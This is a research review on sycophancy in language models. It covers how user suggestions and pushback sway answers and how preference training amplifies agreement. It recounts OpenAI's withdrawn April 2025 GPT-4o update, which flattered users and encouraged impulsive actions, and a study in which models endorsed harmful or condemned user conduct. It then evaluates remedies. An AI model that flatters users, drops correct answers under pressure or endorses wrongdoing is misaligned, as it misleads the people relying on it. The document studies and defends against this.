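A user's suggestion can change a model's answer only if it pushes the model toward the suggested answer by at least the original answer's lead. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the user's wrong answer 20%, a lead of 1.1 in natural log probability. A push of 1.5 changes its answer. If further training raises the right answer to 96% and lowers the wrong one to 2%, the lead is 3.9, and the same push no longer changes the answer. The further-trained model looks more resistant, although the suggestion shifted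 it by the same amount. A larger lead also makes a wrong answer harder to correct.

Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20 and did not generally make suggestions less influential. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and post-training mostly preserved such rankings. A sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement, so some of what looks like deference is a response to seeing the answer in the prompt.

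The results differed when the user pushed back after the model had answered. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly and between 6 and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user named a wrong alternative at this point, models with later training switched to it on 61 to 100% of questions, compared with 12 to 52% when the user made the same suggestion before the question.

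The results for these base models seem to conflict with those in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, where base models often gave in to rebuttals. But the user in that paper could add arguments and citations over several turns, and Yao and colleagues sent a single objection without giving a reason. Yao and colleagues also looked only at which answer letter the model chose, so their results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

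Similar sycophantic behaviour can arise at different training stages. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Tülu 3 gave in to pushback most after fine-tuning on examples, and preference training then reduced this tendency, while OLMo 2 got worse at every stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that agreement more than doubled during direct preference optimization.

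That paper also tested whether preference data causes sycophancy by training 15 models on preference pairs written by different pairs of models. The more sycophantic the writer of the preferred replies was relative to the writer of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became. Because the experiment changed the training data directly, it provides stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of released checkpoints.

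### Why the findings on size differ

Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of a small supervisor's mistakes, whereas Perez and Wei found that larger models agreed more with users. This difference may be because a user's opinion is easier to imitate than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues' experiment with an opinion in every prompt suggests this explanation.

Ease of imitation doesn't fully explain why agreement would rise with size. If even a small model can copy a stated opinion, a larger one has little room to copy it more often. Perez and colleagues' test may be an exception, because the model has to connect the user's background and beliefs with one of two answers, and larger models may be better at this. Seo and colleagues removed that advantage by naming the suggested answer outright, and found that larger models resisted the suggestion more.

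The two findings also concern different kinds of agreement. Burns and colleagues measured how often a student trained on a supervisor's labels repeated that supervisor's wrong labels on questions with right answers. Perez and Wei measured how often a model took the user's side on matters of opinion, with no training on that user's judgements. A larger model's knowledge can help it avoid repeating wrong labels but can hardly help on matters of opinion. Seo and colleagues found that sycophancy fell on factual questions, which fits this explanation well.

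Recent training against sycophancy could also have changed the trend. It may help explain why the closed GPT and Gemini models had lower rates than the open families, but the lack of steady improvement since 2024 suggests it is not the full explanation. Yao and colleagues' results also weaken this explanation. In checks on Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at up to 72 billion, suggestions influenced larger models about as much as smaller ones, and the base models had no later training that could hide an increase with size.

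To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could take base models of several sizes trained on the same text and include a user's opinion in every fine-tuning prompt. They would fine-tune one copy of each model on labels containing a small model's mistakes, and another on labels with equally many mistakes that all side with the user. If the explanation is ease of imitation, larger models should repeat fewer of the small model's mistakes than smaller models do, but just as many of the deferential ones. If it is knowledge, larger models should repeat fewer mistakes of both kinds on factual questions, but not on opinion questions.

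At each size, two further copies of the model would receive the same general training, but only one copy's training would also include examples of correcting mistaken users. If training against sycophancy explains the newer results, agreement should rise with size only in the copies trained without those examples. The researchers would need to test every model before and after training, with and without the user's opinion.

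### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May and described the training in more detail.

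OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable replies.

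A new signal could have this effect even if the old one stayed sound. Suppose, as an invented example, that agreeing with a false claim scores 0.5 points lower than correcting it on the main signal, but 1 point higher in users' ratings. Agreement then scores 0.2 points lower overall if the main signal has 80% of the weight, but 0.1 points higher if it has 60%. Under the ideal formula for RLHF, with β = 5, a model that starts at 30% agreement would end at 14% with the first weighting and 41% with the second.

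OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Training and the A/B test both relied on users' immediate reactions, so the test could miss a bias that those reactions had introduced in training. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were not looking specifically for sycophancy, and no evaluation used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results from users.

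By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. The accounts describe these changes as intentions and don't show how well they worked.

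The diagnosis is OpenAI's own "early assessment". Neither account reports what happened when the company trained the same model without the thumbs-up signal, or with that signal as the only change, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Independent studies of users' preferences make the explanation plausible but can't confirm it for this update. The later comparison of ChatGPT-4o with ChatGPT-5 did not test the version that OpenAI withdrew.

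### How often models endorse what users have done

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, provides the strongest independent evidence that released models side with their users. The researchers measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. Four of the models were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

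| Prompts | Number | Models' average rate of endorsement | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 48% "higher than humans" | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | 47% | None given |

The paper's headline figure, that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On the advice prompts, where the human rate was 39%, the reported increase of 48% would put the models at about 58% if it is relative and at 87% if it is in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which suggests percentage points. Stanford (2026), in its news report on the study, applies the 49% to the advice and Reddit prompts together.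 That also fits percentage points, because the differences of 48 and 51 points average 49.5, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit prompts, where the human rate was 0%.

The human rate for Reddit is 0% because the researchers selected posts where the community's verdict had gone against the post's author. The figure therefore reflects that verdict, not how often an individual reader would side with the author. Still, models endorsed the condemned conduct in about half of the cases. The researchers report that judgements from other online workers gave similar results.

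The rates also leave out replies that took no clear position. For a typical model, about 885 of the 3,027 advice replies and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts counted. The 47% for harmful acts therefore means that models endorsed the act in nearly half of only the replies that took a side. Another language model classified the replies, and the researchers checked its judgements against people's.

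A model that resists one kind of sycophancy, such as accepting a false fact, may still show another, such as endorsing someone's conduct. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports that SmolLM3's final version was less likely than its base version to abandon correct answers, but that its social sycophancy rose from 41% to 75%.

The *Science* study compares finished models with people, so it doesn't show whether training made the models more sycophantic than they were before, or than the judgements they learned from. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, most of the rise on the related social measure came during fine-tuning on example answers. If larger commercial models follow the same pattern, changing only how raters compare replies would leave much of this behaviour in place.

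## Tests of proposed remedies

A developer can try to keep raters' errors out of a model by changing how the student learns from its labels, the reward that training optimizes, what the training prompts say about the feedback, or the feedback itself. Some remedies work only if the developer already knows which bias to look for, and others need some correct answers. Much of the evidence concerns errors other than sycophancy, because few tests so far have measured it.

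### Rewarding the student's own answers

Burns and colleagues designed their confidence loss for a developer who has no correct answers and doesn't know what mistakes the supervisor makes. It gives the student a second target alongside the weak label, which is the student's own current answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer rounded to yes or no).

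CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary fine-tuning loss, extended to labels that are probabilities. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cutoff for rounding moves so that half of the answers in each batch count as "yes", so the method assumes the developer knows roughly how common each answer is.

The two targets combine into one:

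target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's rounded answer.

Suppose the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so training raises the student's confidence in the right answer despite the supervisor's label.

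On the language tasks, the loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student. The researchers had tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets, so the gain probably didn't come from tuning to the test. Students also repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. With a large gap between student and supervisor, stopping training at the best point would have added only about 5 percentage points to PGR, compared with 15 under ordinary fine-tuning. However, the loss made smaller students slightly worse, and on some datasets it had little effect or lowered accuracy.

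The formula can also reinforce a student's own mistakes. Suppose the student wrongly agrees with a user and gives the right answer a probability of only 20%, while the supervisor gives it 70%. The student's 20% is rounded down to zero, so with α at 0.75, the target for the right answer is 0.25 × 0.7, or about 18%. Training then lowers the student's probability for the right answer even though the supervisor was right. Once α exceeds one half, which happens about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, no label can outweigh the student's rounded answer to the same question. After that, labels can reverse an answer only indirectly, for example through what the student learns from other questions.

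The loss should therefore help most when the student starts with the right answer, as a base model often does on a neutral question. A model that already sides with mistaken users may become more confident in doing so. When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's opinion in every prompt, the loss helped on several tasks but left average PGR close to zero. The students may have learned to repeat the opinion while α was still low, and the loss would then have reinforced that behavior.

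A chatbot also writes open-ended replies, which don't divide into a fixed set of answers that a developer can balance. Burns and colleagues consider the balancing step practical only when there are few possible answers. They briefly tried a variant that might suit open-ended text, in which the student's and supervisor's probabilities are multiplied, but it did worse than the main version.

### Stopping early and training in stages

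A developer could try to stop training before the student learns its supervisor's mistakes. Developers who don't have correct answers usually stop when the student best matches weak labels it hasn't trained on. On the language tasks, this gave a PGR about 0.10 lower than stopping when the student was most accurate.

A small set of correct answers may not be enough to find that point. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 points apart, a PGR gain of 0.10 equals 2 points of accuracy, but an accuracy near 75% measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points.

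The usual rule of stopping training when the student best matches the rater's held-out labels would also fail if the rater always sided with the user. The student would match those labels best once it had fully learned to defer to the user, so training would continue until then.

Bootstrapping replaces one large step between supervisor and student with several smaller ones. In the chess experiment, Burns and colleagues had a small model label puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, through two intermediate models. The final students recovered more of the performance gap than students that learned directly from the small model, and the improvement was greatest for the largest students. But bootstrapping gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a larger gap between student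 and supervisor lowered PGR only in chess.

Bootstrapping, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one, needs no correct answers beyond those used to train the first supervisor. But every model in the chain can learn to agree with the user, so smaller steps between models offer no obvious protection against sycophancy.

Burns and colleagues also tried many standard ways to stop a model from fitting bad labels. Stronger weight decay, dropout, averaging parameters over training and restricting training to small parameter updates gave no significant improvement. They also had the student rephrase each question and penalized it for answering the two versions differently. This made no difference on the datasets they tried, although the theory of Lang and colleagues suggests it might help, because a student that treats paraphrases alike is less able to copy isolated mistakes. Burns and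 colleagues didn't tune these methods fully, so the failures are only weak evidence against them.

### Choosing which labels to learn from

Another approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. The simplest version keeps only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the most confident 5 to 20% from each class. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70 to 80%.

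Liu and colleagues select by the student's confidence instead. After ordinary training on weak labels, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the weak labels for those. The second round uses a different loss:

loss = (1 − pᵍ)/g,

where p is the probability the student gives to the weak label and g is a setting between 0 and 1. As g approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, −log p. A larger g weakens the influence of labels that the student thinks are wrong. If the student gives a label a probability of 1%, the ordinary loss pushes that probability up 100 times as hard as a loss with g = 1 would. With g = 0.5, the push is 10 times as hard.

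The tests of the method used the four image datasets with spurious cues. In some tests the supervisor had been trained on balanced data and the student's data were skewed, and in others the reverse was true. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved a supervisor trained on skewed data. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group improved by 21%.

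The method doesn't require the developer to know the groups or any correct answers. When the supervisor is skewed, the method succeeds partly by discarding minority images, which the supervisor labels badly. With such a supervisor, retraining on all the images instead lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while keeping the selection but returning to the ordinary loss lowered it by at most 1 point. Burns and colleagues had tried the same noise-resistant loss in a single round of training and found no improvement, which also suggests that selection matters.

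Prompts in which the user is wrong are the counterpart of the minority images. Discarding them could limit the damage from a deferential supervisor's labels, but would also leave the student with few examples of correcting a user. If the student is already confident when it agrees with mistaken users, selecting labels by its confidence would keep those that endorse the users' mistakes.

Another way to choose is to look at where several supervisors agree. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses this agreement to train a reward model that scores each step in a chain of reasoning about genes. A typical question is whether switching off one gene affects another. The weak labels come partly from a language model that judges each step, and partly from how often models reach the known final answer when they continue the reasoning from that step.

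For each step, Chan and colleagues calculate

consensus = 1 − variance of the labels,

where each label is 0 or 1. The score is 1 if all the labellers agree and 0.75 if they split evenly. A second score averages the consensus over the 20 most similar steps, which adapts the idea of neighbouring examples from Lang and colleagues. The two scores divide the steps into four groups. Training only on steps that everyone finds easy, or mostly on disputed ones, gave poor results, so the method picks a more even mixture and can ignore labels from chosen groups. The researchers report competitive performance with fewer labelled steps.

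The method needs the correct final answer to each question, but not a correct label for each step. Like any method that compares labellers, it misses errors that all the labellers share. If every labeller sided with the user, the method would place the most sycophantic labels in its most reliable group.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer who knows that the bias is towards agreement can add a penalty to the reward that targets it directly. Shapira and colleagues consider all models that agree with false claims no more often than the original model, and choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the model that RLHF would otherwise produce.

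Their Theorem 6 shows that the solution is to subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the score of every reply that agrees with the false claim. RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀, where M₁ and M₀ are the averages of e^(β × score) for agreeing replies and for all others. Subtracting λ multiplies M₁ by e^(−βλ). Agreement therefore stays at its original rate when M₁ × e^(−βλ) = M₀, which gives

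λ = (1/β) × ln(M₁/M₀).

If M₁ is no larger than M₀, optimization would not increase agreement, and λ is 0. The penalty is the same for all agreeing replies because this keeps their relative probabilities as RLHF would have set them. Any other way of reaching the same rate would also change those relative probabilities and so move the model further from the RLHF solution.

For raters who choose agreement 60% of the time, M₁/M₀ is 1.5^β, so λ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, at any optimization pressure. This equals the score advantage the raters gave to agreement. At β = 5, the penalty keeps the model's agreement rate at its original 30%; without it, the rate would rise to 76%. The penalty prevents amplification but doesn't remove existing sycophancy. Lowering the rate to 10% at the same β would take a penalty of about 0.68.

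The penalty needed to keep agreement from rising can be much larger than the average gap in scores. In the earlier example where a few agreeing replies were extremely persuasive, agreeing replies scored only 0.24 points higher on average, but optimization at β = 1 raised agreement from 30% to 90%. A penalty of 0.24 would lower this only to 87%. Theorem 6 gives a penalty of 3.0, which holds agreement at 30%. But the persuasive replies would then grow from 20% to 98% of the agreeing ones, so the model would side with mistaken users as often as before optimization and far more convincingly.

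A separate λ for each prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. This penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time on half of the prompts and 40% of the time on the other half, and the model starts at 30% on both. At β = 5, a single penalty of about 0.17 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 58% on the first half and falls to 2% on the second.

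The penalty also depends on knowing which claims are false and which replies agree with them. Shapira and colleagues suggest detecting agreement with a language-model judge, a small classifier or a linear probe. They warn that agreement can be implicit, as when a reply mentions only evidence that supports the user, and that optimization may exploit a detector's mistakes. If the detector misses one in ten agreeing replies in the 60% example, those replies keep their full advantage, and agreement rises from 30% to 42% at β = 5 and to 74% at β = 10.

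The paper doesn't test this penalty in training. As empirical support, Shapira and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who used a linear probe on a model's activations to detect agreement and subtracted its output from the reward. By their account, this reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. That doesn't show the penalty would work in training, because best-of-N only selects among replies the model already gives, whereas reinforcement learning can change the model until it produces agreement that the probe misses. Shapira and colleagues also leave open whether a minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

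### Describing the evaluator in the prompt

A developer can describe the bias in feedback to the model during training instead of correcting the feedback. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has seen and hope that the model behaves accordingly. In principle, the method requires no correct answers, but the developer must know how each evaluator is biased.

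In their sycophancy test, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether it was correct. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
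| User is wrong | s | 1 |

During training, the evaluator's suggestibility, s, varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility. One comparison group received no descriptions in training, and another received shuffled descriptions that no longer matched the rewards.

A second experiment tested political balance. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on articles written from four progressive or conservative viewpoints and named the viewpoint in the prompt. They then asked the model for "unbiased" writing, a label that had not appeared in training. Another language model judged whether the trained model treated requests from opposite sides of an issue evenly.

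| | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Matching descriptions | Before this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: wrongful agreement | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Addition: accuracy | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |
| Politics: even-handed responses | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Politics: refusals | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 8.7% |

The shuffled descriptions made almost no difference to wrongful agreement or even-handedness, so the improvement came from matching each description to the feedback, not from the extra text. The average for the addition task combines six training runs that learned to respond to the description with three that remained about as sycophantic as the original model. If those three stayed near 47%, the successful six averaged about 9%. A developer would need a way to tell whether a run had succeeded.

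The addition task was also easier than it may appear, because contradicting a mistaken user earned more than agreeing whenever s was below 1. If s was spread evenly over its range, this was true of half the training prompts, so the descriptions helped the model identify feedback that already favored correcting the user. Without descriptions, agreeing and contradicting would then have earned the same on average, so training put little pressure on the model to change. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if every evaluator preferred agreement and differed only in how strongly.

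The political experiment is closer to that case, because all of its training articles were slanted. Ordinary training on these articles reduced even-handedness by 32 percentage points, and matching descriptions recovered 15 of those points. The original model, which was not trained on the articles, remained the most even-handed. A developer who could leave out the biased data would have done better, so the method makes sense only when the data also teach something useful.

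The judge in the political test came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as only an indication of the effect's direction.

Inoculation prompting, which two groups of researchers introduced in 2025, also changes the training prompts. It adds an instruction that justifies the unwanted behaviour, such as "agree with whatever the user says" before a set of sycophantic replies. This is meant to teach the model to associate the behaviour with the instruction, so that the behaviour doesn't appear when the developer leaves the instruction out. The developer must know what the bias is but needn't grade each evaluator.

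Inoculation prompting is meant to keep the flawed part of poor feedback from affecting ordinary use, while evaluation-conditioned training is meant to learn how behaviour changes with the quality of the evaluator and extend that pattern to a better evaluator. The second method requires evaluators that differ in quality, or at least in bias. If all the raters defer equally, there is no pattern to extend, and inoculation prompting may suit the problem better. Harris and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly.

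### Changing who gives feedback and what they are asked to do

All the methods described so far use the feedback as it is. Following an untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, a developer could collect ratings from independent raters instead of the users who wrote the prompts. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it can't help with misconceptions that most people share, or with raters who favour agreement out of courtesy.

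Raters might make fewer mistakes if another model criticized each reply or two models debated the question in front of them. Burns and colleagues note that such methods usually depend on a special feature of the task, such as answers being easier to check than to produce. Sharma and colleagues had raters choose between a correction and a persuasive falsehood, which is much like a debate with one speech on each side. The raters did worse on harder misconceptions. A debate would therefore probably help least where raters already make the most mistakes, unless further rounds or access to sources changed that.

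Raters could also correct example answers instead of ranking replies for a reward model. For each example in the fine-tuning data, a rater would decide whether to replace it with a new reply from the model, and the developer would then fine-tune the model on the revised set. This limits optimization pressure, so a mild bias in the raters accumulates more slowly than under RLHF, but it still accumulates. Suppose that 30% of the examples and 30% of the new replies agree with a mistaken user, and that raters prefer agreement 60% of the time. One round of corrections raises the share that agrees to 34%, compared with 76% under RLHF at β = 5. If the model copies the new proportions and the developer repeats the process, the share reaches 53% after five rounds.

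A developer who knows both the bias and some correct answers can train a model on synthetic examples without using raters. Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on generated prompts in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. Ordinary data often lack examples in which the user is mistaken but the label is correct, and these prompts supply them.

The earlier example of 100 labels gives a rough idea of how many generated prompts a developer might need. If the rater sides with 12 of the 20 mistaken users, 12 labels favour agreement and 8 favour the truth. Adding five generated prompts with mistaken users and correct labels would give the truth a majority of 13 to 12. If the rater sides with all 20, the developer would need 21. These estimates assume that the student treats generated and real prompts alike. A capable student may be able to tell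 them apart, and could then correct users in simple, artificial prompts while still deferring to them in real conversations.

### Feedback from AI models

An AI judge can label far more replies than people can, and it might not share their biases. Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or other models, because sycophancy comes from the raters' preferences rather than from a failure to model them. Whether an AI judge helps depends on where its own preferences come from.

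*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) found that a very small judge can be surprisingly useful. Tao and Li trained a 125-million-parameter model on part of the human comparisons in HH-RLHF and had it label the rest. They then trained larger models by direct preference optimization on these labels or on the original human ones. A separate reward model scored the results.

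Every student scored slightly higher with AI labels than with human ones. A student with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 4.84 with AI labels and 4.63 with human labels, and one with 13 billion averaged 6.91 and 6.69. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of student on 100 prompts, each kind won about half the time.

A more capable judge made little difference. With the same 1.3-billion-parameter student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge produced a score of 4.91. GPT-4, which judged from written instructions without training on the human comparisons, produced 4.52, the lowest of all. Tao and Li also found that when the small judge disagreed with the human rater, its choice was better almost half the time.

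One explanation is that the judge averaged out people's random mistakes, which made its labels cleaner than the originals. It would still have kept any systematic preference for agreement. The evaluation could not reveal this because it did not measure sycophancy, and the models it used to measure overall quality might share the preference.

Tao and Li's labelling method could even strengthen such a preference. Their judge labelled the reply it scored higher as preferred, however small the difference. Suppose people choose agreement over correction 60% of the time in every comparison, and the judge learns this exactly. Agreement then scores slightly higher every time, so all of the judge's labels favour it. If the judge passed on its probabilities instead, the next model would learn the original 60% preference.

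An AI judge that learned from human preferences is therefore a doubtful remedy for biases in those preferences. Judges can also add their own biases, such as the preference for models similar to themselves that Goel and colleagues measured. A judge that checks replies against a reliable source would avoid some of these problems, but it would no longer be a weak supervisor for that part of the task.

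### Over-correction

A remedy can also make a model contradict users who are right. A test that includes only mistaken users can't detect this, because a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score.

The results of Harris and colleagues hint at the problem. For the original model, the rates of wrongful agreement and correct answers add up to 100%, which suggests that wrongful agreement is measured as a share of all answers and that the model agreed with nearly everyone. After evaluation-conditioned training, the two rates add up to 95.4%, and the remaining 4.6% may include users the model wrongly contradicted. The remainder was 0.6% after training without descriptions but 4.0% after training with shuffled ones, so the descriptions may have disrupted the model's answers even when they carried no information. In this test, the harm was small compared with the gain in accuracy.

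An agreement penalty could do more harm without a reliable way to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose a developer applies the penalty of 0.41 to every reply that agrees with the user, at β = 5. As before, the penalty keeps agreement with mistaken users at 30% instead of letting it rise to 76%. Suppose the model also agrees with 95% of users who are right, and that agreeing with them does not otherwise affect the reward. The penalty would lower agreement with these users to 71%.

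| Per 100 prompts | Wrongful agreements prevented | Needless disagreements added |
|---|---|---|
| 50 users are mistaken | 23 | 12 |
| 20 users are mistaken | 9 | 19 |

The same penalty on agreement helps if half of the users are mistaken but does more harm than good if only a fifth are. A balanced test set could therefore make a remedy look beneficial when it would increase errors in ordinary use. The damage would be smaller if raters strongly preferred agreement with true claims, since the reward for agreeing would outweigh the penalty. It would be greatest on questions where raters are unsure, which are also the ones where a user is most likely to know something the rater doesn't.

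Yao and colleagues found that when a model favors its own answer more strongly, it resists wrong suggestions better, but its mistakes are also harder for a user to correct. Methods that make a model more confident, such as the confidence loss, carry this risk. Burns and colleagues tested this loss on single questions with no user to object, so their results don't show whether a student trained this way would still accept a valid correction.

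Developers can measure both kinds of error as Seo and colleagues did, by asking each question with no suggestion, with a correct one and with a wrong one. An effective remedy should reduce the harm from wrong suggestions while keeping most of the benefit from correct ones. Adding reasons to some suggestions would make the test stricter, because a model should change its answer more readily for a sound argument than for bare insistence. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after withdrawing its GPT-4o update would need to include correct suggestions to catch a model that had become needlessly argumentative.
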